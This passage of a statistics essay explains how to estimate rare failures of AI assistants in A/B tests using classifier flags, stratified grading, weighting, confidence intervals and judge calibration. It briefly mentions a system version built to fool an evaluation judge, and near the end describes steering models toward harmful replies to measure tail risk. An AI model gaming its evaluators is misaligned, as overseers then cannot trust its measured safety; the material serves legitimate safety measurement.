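The overlap isn't complete. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) used 5,294 student essays that ChatGPT had scored, with human scores for 30% of them. Stratifying the sample lowered the variance by 16% to 19% compared with correcting a simple random sample. Quality varies from essay to essay, so there is much more variation for scores to explain than in a store of transcripts where one in 5,000 is a failure.

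Work on health records reaches a similar conclusion about errors in the outcome. *Improved Generalized Raking Estimators to Address Dependent Covariate and Failure-Time Outcome Error* (Oh, Shepherd and colleagues, 2020) notes that raking improves precision only to the extent that its auxiliary variables are linearly correlated with the target. In the paper's simulations, that correlation stayed fairly strong when a covariate or the time of an event was inaccurate, but a straight line fitted very poorly when the records were wrong about whether the event had happened. A classifier makes this second kind of error when it misses a failure or flags a transcript that doesn't contain one.

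A developer should therefore focus on the sampling plan first. Correction is still worth adding if the scores vary within strata, because with proper weights and cross-fitting it requires no extra grading and rarely does harm.

### What likelihood methods add

The methods above rely on little besides the sampling probabilities, whereas likelihood methods, such as the offset for balanced samples, also rely on a model. For example, an analyst could make the strong assumption that the log odds of failure rise linearly with the classifier's score, fit that line to the graded transcripts, and add up the predicted probabilities of failure for the ungraded ones. This would give a fairly precise estimate of the missed failures even though graders found none.

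The precision comes from the assumption. In the example with finer scores, 12% of the 500 highest-scoring flags and 1% of the other 2,080 are failures, about a 12-fold drop. If the failure rate dropped by the same factor for the 10,000 transcripts just below the threshold, and again for the remaining 487,420, the off arm would have about 38 missed failures. If it dropped only fivefold at each step, there would be about 207. The true number is 20. The graded flags can't show which curve is right, because the curves differ below the threshold, where graders have read almost none of the transcripts.

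Lumley and Chen warn of modelling errors that are hard to detect. Such errors may not be plausible in every study, but a model that extrapolates from flagged to unflagged transcripts seems especially risky, because the failures the classifier misses probably differ in kind from those it catches. A model that adjusts the risk ratio within the flagged transcripts is less risky and easier to check, because graders have read hundreds of them.

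### Intervals when few failures turn up

Most software builds a 95% interval by going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. This assumes that the estimate would follow a bell curve over repeated studies and that the standard error is accurate, neither of which is true with only a handful of failures.

Suppose graders had read only 100 flagged transcripts per arm and confirmed three failures with the feature off and six with it on. The ratio is 2 if we ignore the small difference in the number of flags.

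| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation for the ratio | −0.8 to 4.8 |
| Normal approximation for its logarithm | 0.5 to 8.0 |
| Likelihood | 0.5 to 9.5 |
| Exact | 0.4 to 12.4 |

The first interval includes negative ratios, which are impossible. Computing the interval on the log scale, as was done earlier for the risk ratio, avoids this. The likelihood interval contains every ratio that makes the observed counts at least 15% as probable as the best-fitting ratio does. The exact interval uses binomial probabilities, without approximation, for how nine failures could have split between the arms, and it tends to be too wide. With 31 and 60 failures in the arms, the last three intervals nearly agree, so the choice of interval matters mainly when an arm has fewer than about ten failures.

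A *bootstrap*, another common choice, draws many new samples from the graded transcripts, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies among them. It doesn't require a variance formula, and Song and colleagues list versions for prediction-powered estimates. It is unreliable when counts are tiny. If the off arm has three failures in 100 graded transcripts, about 5% of the new samples will contain none, making the ratio infinite.

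### When one transcript carries the estimate

Absolute rates have a worse problem because, as with Neyman's split, the standard error is far too small when graders find no failures among the unflagged transcripts. Here the normal approximation puts the off arm's failures between 49 and 112. If the unflagged transcripts contained 1,000 more failures, a random sample of 200 would miss all of them about two thirds of the time, and the interval would then be the same. A bootstrap doesn't fix this, since it can't draw a failure that isn't in the sample.

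Finding one unflagged failure would be no better, because the risk ratio would then depend heavily on which arm it was in. A failure in the off arm would raise that arm's estimate from 81 to 2,568 and lower the ratio from 1.98 to 0.06. If the failure were in the on arm instead, the ratio would rise to about 33.

The *effective sample size* is the number of randomly chosen transcripts that would give the same precision as the weighted sample. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) gives a formula for it that compares the variance of a random sample with the estimated variance of the weighted one. For the off arm's 1,000 gradings, the formula gives about 155,000 if graders find no unflagged failure and about 200 if they find one. The true effective sample size, which can be calculated only from the real number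 of missed failures, is 1,000. So when graders read 200 unflagged transcripts, the weighted sample estimates the absolute rate no more precisely than 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would.

The *gamma interval*, which Bayer and colleagues adapt from earlier work on disease rates, handles this more accurately. It treats the weighted total as if it came from a smaller number of equally weighted failures. For the upper limit, it adds one imaginary failure with the largest weight in the sample. In the off arm, the interval runs from 52 to about 9,200 failures, which is too wide to be useful for planning but reflects what reading 200 unflagged transcripts can rule out. In simulations that Bayer and colleagues cite, 95% normal intervals covered the true value less than 85% of the time when prevalence was below 2%.

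The ordinary binomial formula is not valid when applied to the weighted rate and the number of gradings. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, explains that the equivalent shortcut fails for search engines' recall because assessors usually sample retrieved and unretrieved documents at different rates.

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran into these problems in *Pro-Active Inference* when they tried several estimators on 142,404 real credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. That fraud rate is about eight times the failure rate in the off arm. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, three methods that used a model's scores to choose what to label had 95% intervals that covered the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time. With random selection, the intervals covered it 92% of the time, with or without a correction.

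The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the score-guided methods seldom selected them. Wu and colleagues suspect that when a sample contains none of these frauds, both the estimate and its standard error are too small. The off arm has a more severe form of this problem. Wu and colleagues' sampling rule reserved half of its selection probability for uniform sampling, so even a high floor doesn't guarantee good intervals.

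Liu and colleagues found the same fault where outcomes were much more common. One of their procedures used a pilot round of grading to set the number of labels in each stratum. Its estimate and its variance estimate were both unbiased, but its intervals covered the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. The variance estimate was usually too low, with a median of only 55% to 75% of the true variance, but occasional very large values made it right on average. When they used the true variance instead, coverage rose to 94–95%.

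Pooling the pilot labels with the later ones adds bias. If a pilot finds no failures in a stratum, the procedure grades few more transcripts there, so the pilot's zeros make up most of that stratum's average. Liu and colleagues' most accurate pooled procedure had lower error than a plan based on scores alone for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but its 95% intervals covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. A team that wants a trustworthy interval may have to accept a slightly less accurate estimate.

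### Future conversations and repeat users

The developer also has to decide whether its interval should describe only the million transcripts it has or future conversations as well. Survey software usually assumes the first. If graders read 1,000 flagged transcripts per arm, that assumption gives an interval for the risk ratio of about 1.4 to 2.8, instead of the 1.3 to 3.1 calculated earlier. If they read every flagged transcript, the interval would shrink to a single value. The wider interval is the right one for deciding whether to keep a feature, because that decision affects future conversations. Wu and colleagues show how to add the variance that the narrower interval omits to a corrected estimate without collecting more labels.

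Both intervals assume that failures occur independently, but the on arm's 200 failures come from 120 users. Suppose 70 of them had one failure, 30 had two, 10 had three and 10 had four. If the arm had happened to get a different set of users, the four failures from one user would have been all present or all absent. Such a user adds 4², or 16, to the variance of the total, while four independent failures would add 4. Summed over all users, the variance is 440 instead of 200. In the off arm, where 65 users had one failure, 10 had two and 5 had three, it is 150 instead of 100.

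Allowing for this widens the interval for the risk ratio from 1.5–2.6 to about 1.4–2.8 if graders read every flagged transcript, and from 1.3–3.1 to about 1.2–3.2 if they read only 1,000 per arm. The interval widens less with the smaller sample because that sample seldom includes two failures by the same person.

To allow for correlation between transcripts from the same user, the analyst sums each user's weighted errors before squaring them, which gives a *cluster-robust* standard error. In a bootstrap, the analyst resamples whole users instead of transcripts. Users are also the natural unit because the developer randomised users, and the feature may change everything a user does.

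Ignoring clusters can make confidence intervals far too narrow when the clusters are large and the items within each are alike. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) estimated how often Japan's prime minister appeared on television news, using 67,062 frames from 2,266 broadcasts. Standard prediction-powered intervals, which treat the frames as independent, contained the true share only 25% to 54% of the time. Cluster-robust intervals contained it 93% to 95% of the time in every setting but one, in which few broadcasts had labels. Neighbouring frames are much more alike than one user's conversations, so a developer who ignored clustering by user would get intervals that were not as far off.

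Broska and Howes also found that a fixed number of labels was best spread over as many broadcasts as possible. When people labelled 5% of the frames, labelling whole broadcasts instead nearly doubled the typical error. For transcripts, the equivalent would be to grade one flagged conversation from each of many users before grading a second from anyone, with weights that account for users having different numbers of flagged conversations. Broska and Howes's formulas don't cover that plan, because they require the chance of labelling to be unrelated to the predictions. A developer that samples by score would need the weighted estimators above, with standard errors clustered by user.

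## Checking whether the classifier errs equally in both arms

The cheapest analysis would skip the graders and compare the number of flags in each arm. In the running example, this would miss almost all of the feature's effect. Failures double, but flags rise by only 3% because each arm also has about 2,500 false flags. A developer that knows how often its classifier errs can try to estimate the number of failures from the number of flags, but this works badly when failures are rare.

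### Correcting the flag counts

Rogan and Gladen published the usual correction in 1978, for screening tests. It is the formula given earlier for graders' verdicts, applied to flags. If s is the classifier's sensitivity and f is its false positive rate, then

failure rate = (flag rate − f) ÷ (s − f).

Pinterest applies the correction only when its labeller's false positive rate is no longer negligible compared with the measured rate, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers, and estimates s and f from answers that both people and the model have graded.

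In the off arm, the flag rate is 0.5159%. Subtracting f (0.5%) leaves 0.0159%, and dividing by 0.795 gives the true failure rate of 0.02%. The same steps give 0.04% for the on arm, so the risk ratio is 2.0. But the subtraction removes 97% of the off arm's flag rate, so a tiny error in f greatly changes the remainder.

| Assumed false positive rate | Failures per 100,000, feature off | Failures per 100,000, feature on | Risk ratio |
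|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49% | 33 | 53 | 1.6 |
| 0.50% (correct) | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 0.51% | 7 | 27 | 3.7 |
| 0.52% | −5 | 15 | none |

An error of 0.0001 in a false positive rate of 0.005 changes the estimated failure rate with the feature off by 63%. Graders would have to read about 1.9 million random harmless transcripts, nearly twice as many as the developer has, to measure the false positive rate that accurately. Dobi and colleagues show that for rare violations, uncertainty about the false positive rate dominates the variance of the corrected estimate.

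The error matters less for the risk difference. If f is the same in both arms, it cancels when the developer subtracts one flag rate from the other. The on arm has about 80 more flags, and dividing 80 by 0.795 gives the correct number of extra failures, 100. But chance variation in the flag counts alone gives a 95% interval from about 80 fewer failures to 280 more.

If f differs between the arms, the correction can produce a false effect. Suppose the feature has no effect on failures but makes conversations longer, which raises the false positive rate from 0.50% to 0.51%. A developer that assumed 0.50% for both arms would estimate a risk ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.

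*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem for comparisons between two models. Fiedler recommends reporting J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, separately for each model, because an error in a single correction for both models grows as J shrinks. On a set of biology questions, one judge's J was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. Using a shared correction on these questions produced a negative estimate of the difference in accuracy with high confidence, when the true difference was positive.

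These diagnostics would not warn the developer. The classifier's J is 0.795, which looks excellent, and a rise in the false positive rate from 0.50% to 0.51% would lower it by only 0.0001. Fiedler's examples concern accuracy on exam questions, where right and wrong answers are both common, but when failures are this rare, the correction can be useless even if J is high.

Grading flagged transcripts avoids most of the difficulty. The developer no longer needs f, because the correction reduces to dividing the rate of flagged failures by s. Grading 1,000 of the off arm's flags would also let the developer estimate f to within about 0.00004. The developer still doesn't know how many failures the classifier missed in each arm.

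### When the classifier's errors cause bias

If the classifier only guides the sampling, and graders read a random part of every stratum, its errors don't bias a properly weighted estimate. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of failures with the feature off and 60% with it on. If the on arm has 200 failures, the classifier flags 120 and misses 80, but the weighted estimate still averages 200 over many samples. The lower sensitivity does make the estimate less precise. The limit on the gain over random sampling, 1/(1 − sensitivity), is 5 in the off arm and 2.5 in the on arm.

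If graders read only flagged transcripts, the same difference in sensitivity does bias the estimate, turning a true risk ratio of 2.0 into 1.5. Grading more flagged transcripts would narrow the interval around 1.5 without removing the bias.

Mitani, Mercaldo and colleagues (2021), in *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata*, tested three ways to analyze samples chosen using faulty records. In the survey they studied, about trust in healthcare, investigators had selected people by the race listed in their medical records. Patients often reported a different race, and how often they did so depended on whether they trusted the healthcare system.

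In simulations with errors of this kind, the true log odds ratio for one group was 1.25, and the weighted analysis gave 1.25 on average. Ignoring the sampling gave 0.96, and adding the recorded race to the regression gave 0.02, which would have hidden the association. When the errors were unrelated to trust, all three methods were unbiased, and ignoring the weights gave smaller standard errors.

A developer could make the same mistake by adjusting for the flag in its regression. With sensitivities of 80% and 60%, the odds ratio is 2.0 overall, but 1.5 among flagged transcripts and 4.0 among unflagged ones. Adjusting for the flag compares the arms within each of these two groups, but the developer wants the overall comparison.

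Faulty records can still be very useful for choosing a sample. Lotspeich, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification*, examined 2,012 fully audited records of patients with HIV. They report a 63% false positive rate for AIDS-related illnesses, which must be the share of recorded illnesses that were false, since only 8% of patients had one recorded. Even so, when they pretended that auditors had checked only 200 records, choosing equal numbers by recorded outcome and treatment history gave a variance more than 80% lower than choosing at random.

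With 2,000 gradings, graders would find almost no unflagged failures, so the developer can't rely on weights to correct for unequal classifier errors. The developer's best estimate comes from flagged transcripts and equals the true risk ratio multiplied by the classifier's sensitivity in the on arm and divided by its sensitivity in the off arm. The developer therefore needs evidence that the two sensitivities are similar.

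### How one classifier can err differently in two arms

A classifier without access to the arm labels can still miss a larger share of failures in one arm than in the other. Suppose the feature is memory, and the classifier catches 90% of failures in short conversations and 50% in long ones. With memory off, 75 of the 100 failures occur in short conversations, so the classifier catches 80% overall. With memory on, conversations are longer and only 50 of the 200 failures occur in short ones, so it catches 60%.

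Judges of AI agents show this kind of drop. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three language models that judged whether agents had completed web tasks. The judges recognised 84–88% of the successes that experts had identified in the shortest third of runs, but 18–48% in the longest third. Length may not be the only cause, since long runs probably differ in other ways too.

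Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority answer may widen the gap, because voting makes the judge's usual answer more common, whether that answer is right or wrong. One of these judges recognised 88% of successes in short runs and 36% in long ones. If its errors were independent from one attempt to the next, a majority of three attempts would recognise 96% in short runs and 30% in long ones.

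Allowing for length can remove the bias if the developer knows the classifier's sensitivity at each length. In the example, the developer would divide the flagged failures by 0.9 for short conversations and 0.5 for long ones, then add the results within each arm, which gives 100 failures in one arm and 200 in the other. This correction still counts every failure that memory causes by making conversations longer, so it doesn't remove part of the feature's effect, as the other adjustment for length would.

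If the feature is a new model, a judge may also favour the writing of models like itself, which Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, cites as a source of unequal error. His *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows that equal judge error shrinks the measured difference between two versions of a product but keeps its direction, while unequal error can reverse it. In his example, a change raises the share of good answers by 2.0 points to 65%. If the judge recognises good answers from the new version 3 points less often, the measured share falls by 0.25 points.

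A gap of 3 points distorts the developer's estimate much less. If sensitivity were 80% with the feature off and 77% with it on, grading the flagged transcripts would give a risk ratio of 1.93 instead of 2.0. A gap this size matters more in Schultzberg's example because the outcome is common and the real change is small. The developer should worry about gaps of 10 or 20 points, which could plausibly result from changes in length.

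A good overall score doesn't rule out such gaps. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about things that don't exist, such as invented films, and varied the follow-up prompt. An automatic scorer marked answers that made unsupported claims. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916 over 288 answers, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another. These rates came from small counts, and a test couldn't rule out that the scorer was equally accurate for every prompt.

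The stronger evidence comes from 300 pairs of a question and a model, for which Crayton compared answers to several prompts. A prompt that expressed certainty produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one when the automatic scorer graded the answers, but only 2.3 points more when a second language model, used as the reference, graded them. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher than the reference's, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. No person graded the answers, so the results show that the automatic graders disagreed but not which was right.

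### Pinterest's shared calibration

Pinterest assumes that a score means the same thing in every arm. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has measured unwanted or otherwise notable content in the company's A/B tests since January 2026. It covers about 100 experiments a day. Labelling enough items separately for every arm would take about a billion labels a year per content category.

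The system instead reuses labels from Pinterest's daily sample of the whole site. It sorts items into bands by classifier score, often ten, and estimates what share of views in each band went to items that belong to the category. For each arm it then calculates

estimated rate = sum over bands of (band's share of the arm's views) × (band's rate across the whole site).

The first factor comes from each arm's own logs and the second is the same for all arms, so the experiment needs no labels of its own.

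In the first treatment arm of one experiment, Pinterest removed items that scored at least 0.70 for one category. In the second, it removed items that scored at least 0.10 for another category. It also had a language model label samples from each arm directly, which gives a check on the shared calibration.

| | Control | Treatment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First category, direct labels | 3.61% | 2.91% | 19% |
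| First category, shared calibration | 3.81% | 2.78% | 27% |
| Second category, direct labels | 1.32% | 1.01% | 24% |
| Second category, shared calibration | 1.36% | 0.87% | 36% |

The shared calibration overstated the fall in percentage points by about half in both categories. Chance may explain some of this, though both estimates lie just outside the 95% intervals around the directly measured falls. Xu and colleagues say that the effects agree in sign and magnitude. One estimate for a single arm, 0.87%, is below the reference's interval of 0.91% to 1.11%, although they say that all such estimates lie within the reference's intervals.

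Unequal calibration is a possible cause. When the filter removes high-scoring items, the recommender must replace them, and for users who like that kind of content it may pick low-scoring items that still belong to the category. A low-scoring item shown in the treatment arm would then be more likely to belong to the category than a low-scoring item on the site as a whole. Xu and colleagues don't offer this explanation for the experiment, but they acknowledge that a band's rate can differ between parts of the site. For example, an art item may be more likely to be AI-generated than a home decor item with the same score.

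An extreme version of this experiment would test a safety feature that blocks every reply the classifier flags. If the classifier flagged 80 of 100 failures with the feature off, the other 20 would remain with the feature on, but the number of flags would fall to zero.

Across about 300 audits, the system's 95% interval contained the directly measured rate 92% of the time. That is a good result, especially since the direct measurements have sampling error too. But the audits include daily checks of the whole site, and Xu and colleagues don't report how many compared the arms of an experiment. An accurate estimate for the whole site is only weak evidence that a score means the same thing in both arms.

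The reference labels also came from a language model, not from people. Pinterest checks that model against experts, but the shared calibration uses labels from the same source. If the model consistently mislabelled some kind of content, both methods would make the same error and the audit wouldn't reveal it.

Repeating the measurement daily doesn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, Pinterest's system found a 4% fall because its daily estimates were consistently lower in the treatment arm. Direct labels were too imprecise to establish this fall. However, a calibration error that lasted throughout the experiment could produce the same pattern. The system found no change in an experiment that only redesigned an icon, which is some reassurance that it doesn't regularly report false effects.

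Using the same calibration for both arms could fail completely for transcripts. Most of Pinterest's experiments change which items people see, and an item belongs to the same category in either arm, but a memory feature changes the replies themselves. In the running example, when the arms are combined, 4.6% of flagged transcripts and about 0.006% of unflagged ones are failures. Applying these rates to each arm gives 148 failures with the feature off and 152 with it on, a risk ratio of 1.02.

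### Comparing the scores of confirmed failures

Xu and colleagues suggest testing whether each score band has the same rate in every group, though they haven't yet deployed such a test. The developer needs a different test, because the feature's real effect would show up in this one as a calibration problem. In the running example, 3.1% of flagged transcripts are failures with the feature off and 6.0% with it on, although the classifier is equally accurate in both arms.

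If the classifier is equally sensitive in both arms at every threshold, the failures' scores should have the same distribution in both. In the earlier example, 60 of the off arm's 80 flagged failures are among its 500 highest-scoring flags. The same score cut-off should therefore capture about three quarters of the on arm's flagged failures. If it captures only half, failures in the on arm tend to score lower, and more of them have probably scored too low to be flagged.

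This check needs no extra gradings, but it can detect only large differences. With 31 confirmed failures from the off arm and 60 from the on arm, the developer would have about a 70% chance of detecting a drop from three quarters to half. The developer should also compare short and long conversations separately if there are enough failures. Even if scores above the threshold are similar in both arms, the classifier may miss different shares of the failures below it, and a random check of unflagged transcripts has too little statistical power to show whether it does.

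*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) recommends a more direct audit, in which a more trusted source grades a small sample from each version of a system. The audit then tests whether the judge's scores, once calibrated, are right on average for that version. One version, designed to fool the judge, failed the audit. The smallest samples in the paper covered 5% of the data. At that rate, the developer would grade 25,000 transcripts per arm and find about five failures in the off arm.

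### Using a second detector

A second detector can find some failures that the classifier missed. It doesn't have to be very sensitive, but it should raise few false alarms and work differently from the classifier. User complaints or a language model from another company might be suitable.

Suppose the second detector catches half the failures in each arm and flags 0.05% of harmless transcripts. Graders read every transcript it flags, about 300 from the off arm and 350 from the on arm, and confirm 50 and 100 of them as failures, respectively. The original classifier had flagged 40 of the 50 and 60 of the 100, so its estimated sensitivity is 80% in the off arm and 60% in the on arm.

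The developer can then correct the estimate from flagged transcripts by multiplying 1.5 by 80/60, which gives 2.0, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 3.3. The uncorrected interval is about 0.95 to 2.4. Most of the uncertainty still comes from the original sample of flags, so removing this bias seems worth 650 gradings.

The calculation assumes that the two detectors miss failures independently. If both miss more failures in long conversations, the failures that the second detector finds will mostly be ones that are easy to detect, and the classifier's sensitivity will be overestimated. For example, if the second detector catches 70% of failures in short conversations and 30% in long ones, the developer would estimate the classifier's sensitivities at 85% and 68%, which are both too high. The corrected risk ratio would be 1.9, which is still much better than 1.5. Comparing the detectors separately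 within short and long conversations would remove the rest of this bias.

With three independent judges, the error rates can mathematically be estimated without human labels. Ameur and colleagues found that this worked well in simulations until the judges' errors became correlated, when the average error of the estimates rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. Random human audits kept it at or below 1 point. Even 1 point is 50 times the off arm's failure rate, so the developer still needs graders to confirm what the detectors find.

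It also helps to repeat the whole analysis with another classifier, because different language models make different kinds of errors and a result can depend on which one a researcher chose (*Benchmark Illusion*, 2026). *RAW* (2026), a study of how users respond when a chatbot refuses a request, repeated its analysis with a second classifier for this reason. It also calculated what share of the recorded refusals would have to be false for each result to disappear. For its seven significant results, that share was 24% to 51%, at least twice the observed disagreement between classifiers.

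### Planting known failures

The developer can also measure sensitivity by creating failures. It takes ordinary conversations from both arms, replaces a reply in each with one that meets the written definition of a failure, and runs the classifier on the edited conversations. Graders only have to confirm that the edited replies are failures.

With 400 planted failures per arm, the developer could estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 4 percentage points and one of 60% to within about 5, which is far more precise than the estimate from a second detector. The developer can also put the same bad reply in a short conversation and a long one to see whether length alone affects the classifier.

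But planted failures may be easier to catch than real ones. A writer who plants agreement with a delusion will probably make it more explicit than a model that drifts into agreement over forty messages. A classifier that catches 95% of planted failures in both arms could still miss many of the subtle ones that memory causes. To reduce this problem, the developer can copy the wording and placement of real failures that graders have confirmed, including those with low classifier scores. This still leaves out any kind of failure that nobody has found.

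A planted test is therefore better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If the classifier misses more planted failures in memory conversations, it probably misses more real ones there too.

### Reporting the result under different assumptions

Since no check is conclusive, the developer should publish the risk ratio under several assumptions about the classifier's sensitivity in each arm. Grading the flagged transcripts in the original running example gave a ratio of 2.0. To correct this ratio, the developer multiplies it by the off arm's sensitivity and divides by the on arm's.

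| Assumed sensitivity, feature off | On: 60% | On: 80% | On: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

If the classifier is equally sensitive in both arms, the estimated ratio is 2.0, whether the classifier is good or poor. The estimate would fall to 1, meaning no effect, if the classifier were twice as sensitive with the feature on. The 95% interval began at 1.3, so a smaller difference would make the evidence of harm inconclusive. For example, the interval would include 1 if the sensitivities were 60% with the feature off and 80% with it on.

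The table doesn't include sampling error, which the developer should also report. If each sensitivity could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, the estimates range from 1.3 to 3.0, and their 95% intervals together cover about 0.9 to 4.6. A reader who finds most of that range implausible can see which assumption to dispute.

### Putting bounds on a judge's errors

Some statistical methods build limits like these into the estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine a small set of human labels with a much larger set from a language-model judge. They use *constrained maximum likelihood* to find the failure rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that make both sets of labels most probable, allowing only error rates within certain bounds.

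Shen and colleagues compute the bounds from the human labels. They start by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, update on the human-graded answers, and keep the central 75% of the resulting distribution. More human labels give tighter bounds. In the stratified version, each group of answers with similar judge confidence has its own failure rate, error rates and bounds.

On tests with toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and the stratified version reduced it by up to about 30%. Gains were largest with few human labels. The method lowers variance but adds some bias, which doesn't disappear with more data if the bounds exclude the true error rates. Shen and colleagues derive this trade-off for fixed error rates. Their theory doesn't cover bounds estimated from the same labels the method analyses.

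They also show that when failures are rare, a mistake about the false positive rate causes much more bias than an equal mistake about sensitivity. At the off arm's failure rate of 0.02%, the bias is about 5,000 times as large.

The method would not help with a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the off arm. Graders would usually find no failures in it, and the classifier would have flagged about five of the harmless transcripts. The bounds would then be about 13% to 88% for sensitivity and 0.34% to 0.88% for the false positive rate. The arm's flag rate of 0.52% lies within the range for the false positive rate, so false positives alone could explain every flag, and the method would estimate a failure rate of zero.

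When nobody has tested a judge on some kinds of case, Ameur and colleagues take a more cautious approach and allow the success rate among those cases to be anything from 0% to 100%. In their example, untested cases make up 20% of the total, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. That range contains the true value of 52.5%, but not the 43.1% obtained by extrapolating from short runs. For a failure that affects one transcript in 5,000, a range 20 percentage points wide would be useless.

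Bounding the ratio of the two sensitivities is more practical, because the developer can then estimate the risk ratio without knowing either sensitivity. Suppose grading the flags gives a risk ratio of 1.5, and the developer's checks suggest that the classifier is between 70% and 100% as sensitive in the on arm as in the off arm. The corrected risk ratio is then between 1.5 and 2.1, and allowing for chance widens the range to about 0.95 to 3.4.

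## Setting the budget and grading in waves

The width of the interval for the risk ratio depends mainly on how many failures graders confirm in each arm. A developer can therefore start from the smallest effect it wants to detect, work out how many confirmed failures that requires, and set the grading budget accordingly. If the effect is small, there may be too few flagged transcripts to reach that number, even with budget left.

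### How many failures the study needs

A common target is 80% *power* at the 5% level. If the feature has no effect, the study then has a 5% chance of reporting one by mistake. If the effect is as large as the developer assumed, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. To reach this target, the logarithm of the true risk ratio has to be 2.80 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the power). If graders confirm *a* failures with the feature off and the true ratio is *R*, they will confirm about *R* × *a* with it on, so

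1/*a* + 1/(*R* × *a*) = (log *R* ÷ 2.80)².

For a ratio of 2, the right-hand side is 0.061, so the study needs about 25 confirmed failures with the feature off and 49 with it on. In the running example, graders find one failure in every 32 flagged transcripts from the off arm and one in every 17 from the on arm, so they must read about 800 flagged transcripts from each arm.

| True risk ratio | Failures needed, feature off | Failures needed, feature on | Flagged transcripts to grade |
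|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 26 | 580 |
| 2 | 25 | 49 | 1,600 |
| 1.5 | 80 | 120 | 5,200 (every flag) |
| 1.25 | 284 | 355 | 18,400 (more than exist) |

The example's budget of 2,000 gradings would give an 88% chance of detecting a ratio of 2, but only a 41% chance of detecting 1.5. Allowing for users who have several failures raises the number of gradings needed from 1,600 to almost 2,000. A language model's ratings replaced most of the human ratings in Kim's example, but adding them here would save very few gradings because failures are so rare.

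The table also assumes perfect graders. With single votes from the imperfect graders in the earlier example, a true ratio of 2 appears as 1.35, and the developer would need about 4,100 gradings to distinguish that from 1. Adding a second vote on the first-round positives reduces the total to about 2,560 gradings, of which only about 200 are second votes. That is still 60% more than perfect graders would need, partly because only 72% of the real failures receive two positive votes. The 2,560 figure also assumes that the two graders err independently, so a cautious developer would budget for more gradings.

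### When the flagged transcripts run out

Detecting a ratio of 1.5 requires grading every flagged transcript. With imperfect graders and a second vote, even grading all of them would give only a 63% chance of detecting it. Smaller increases can't be reliably detected from these flags with any grading budget, because the off arm contains only 80 flagged failures. A perfect classifier would flag all 100 failures in the off arm, but that would only lower the smallest ratio the study could reliably detect from 1.5 to 1.44.

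Collecting more transcripts helps more. Every additional 62,500 off-arm transcripts yield about ten more flagged failures, and graders have to read about 320 flagged transcripts to find them. To detect a ratio of 1.25, the developer would need about 1.8 million transcripts per arm. But running the experiment for longer may change the ratio, because a system with memory has stored more about each user after six months than after one. The developer can avoid this problem by adding users instead.

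The developer could also lower the classifier's threshold. In the earlier example, this would mean grading the 10,000 unflagged transcripts nearest the threshold to find ten of the off arm's missed failures, about 30 times as many gradings as finding ten more through extra traffic. Lowering the threshold would also raise sensitivity from 80% to 90%, so the share of failures missed could differ less between the two arms. A developer with plenty of traffic therefore has reason to grade a sample of these unflagged transcripts, but not all of them.

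### Sampling from a deliberately worse model

A developer that controls the model can also make failures more common on purpose. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular question, even if it does so only once in 10,000 attempts. They draw *k* replies from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. Each harmful reply then gets a weight, which is the original model's probability of writing that exact reply divided by the altered copy's:

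harmful reply rate = (1/*k*) × sum over harmful replies of (original's probability ÷ altered copy's probability).

Suppose the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each harmful reply, and a tenth of its replies are harmful. Of 500 replies, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as a thousandth of a reply. The original's estimated rate of harmful replies is therefore 0.05 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones. This technique, *importance sampling*, uses the same idea as inverse-probability weighting, but it samples new replies instead of existing transcripts.

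Making the altered copy is the hard part. Angell and colleagues use *activation steering*. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of the difference while the model writes. Too large a multiple produces harmful replies that the original would almost never write, which makes the weights erratic. To keep the copy close to the original, they blend the two models' predictions for each word and switch back to the original after the first part of the reply. They choose the strength, the blend and the switching point by testing them on a tenth of the questions.

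Angell and colleagues tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely reply, but with 74% of them at least once when it made 10,000 attempts at each. Estimates from 1,000 weighted replies mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across all their tests, including tests for flattery and invented facts, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. If the true rate is one in 10,000, then 10,000 ordinary replies contain about one harmful reply, which is too few to check an estimate against.

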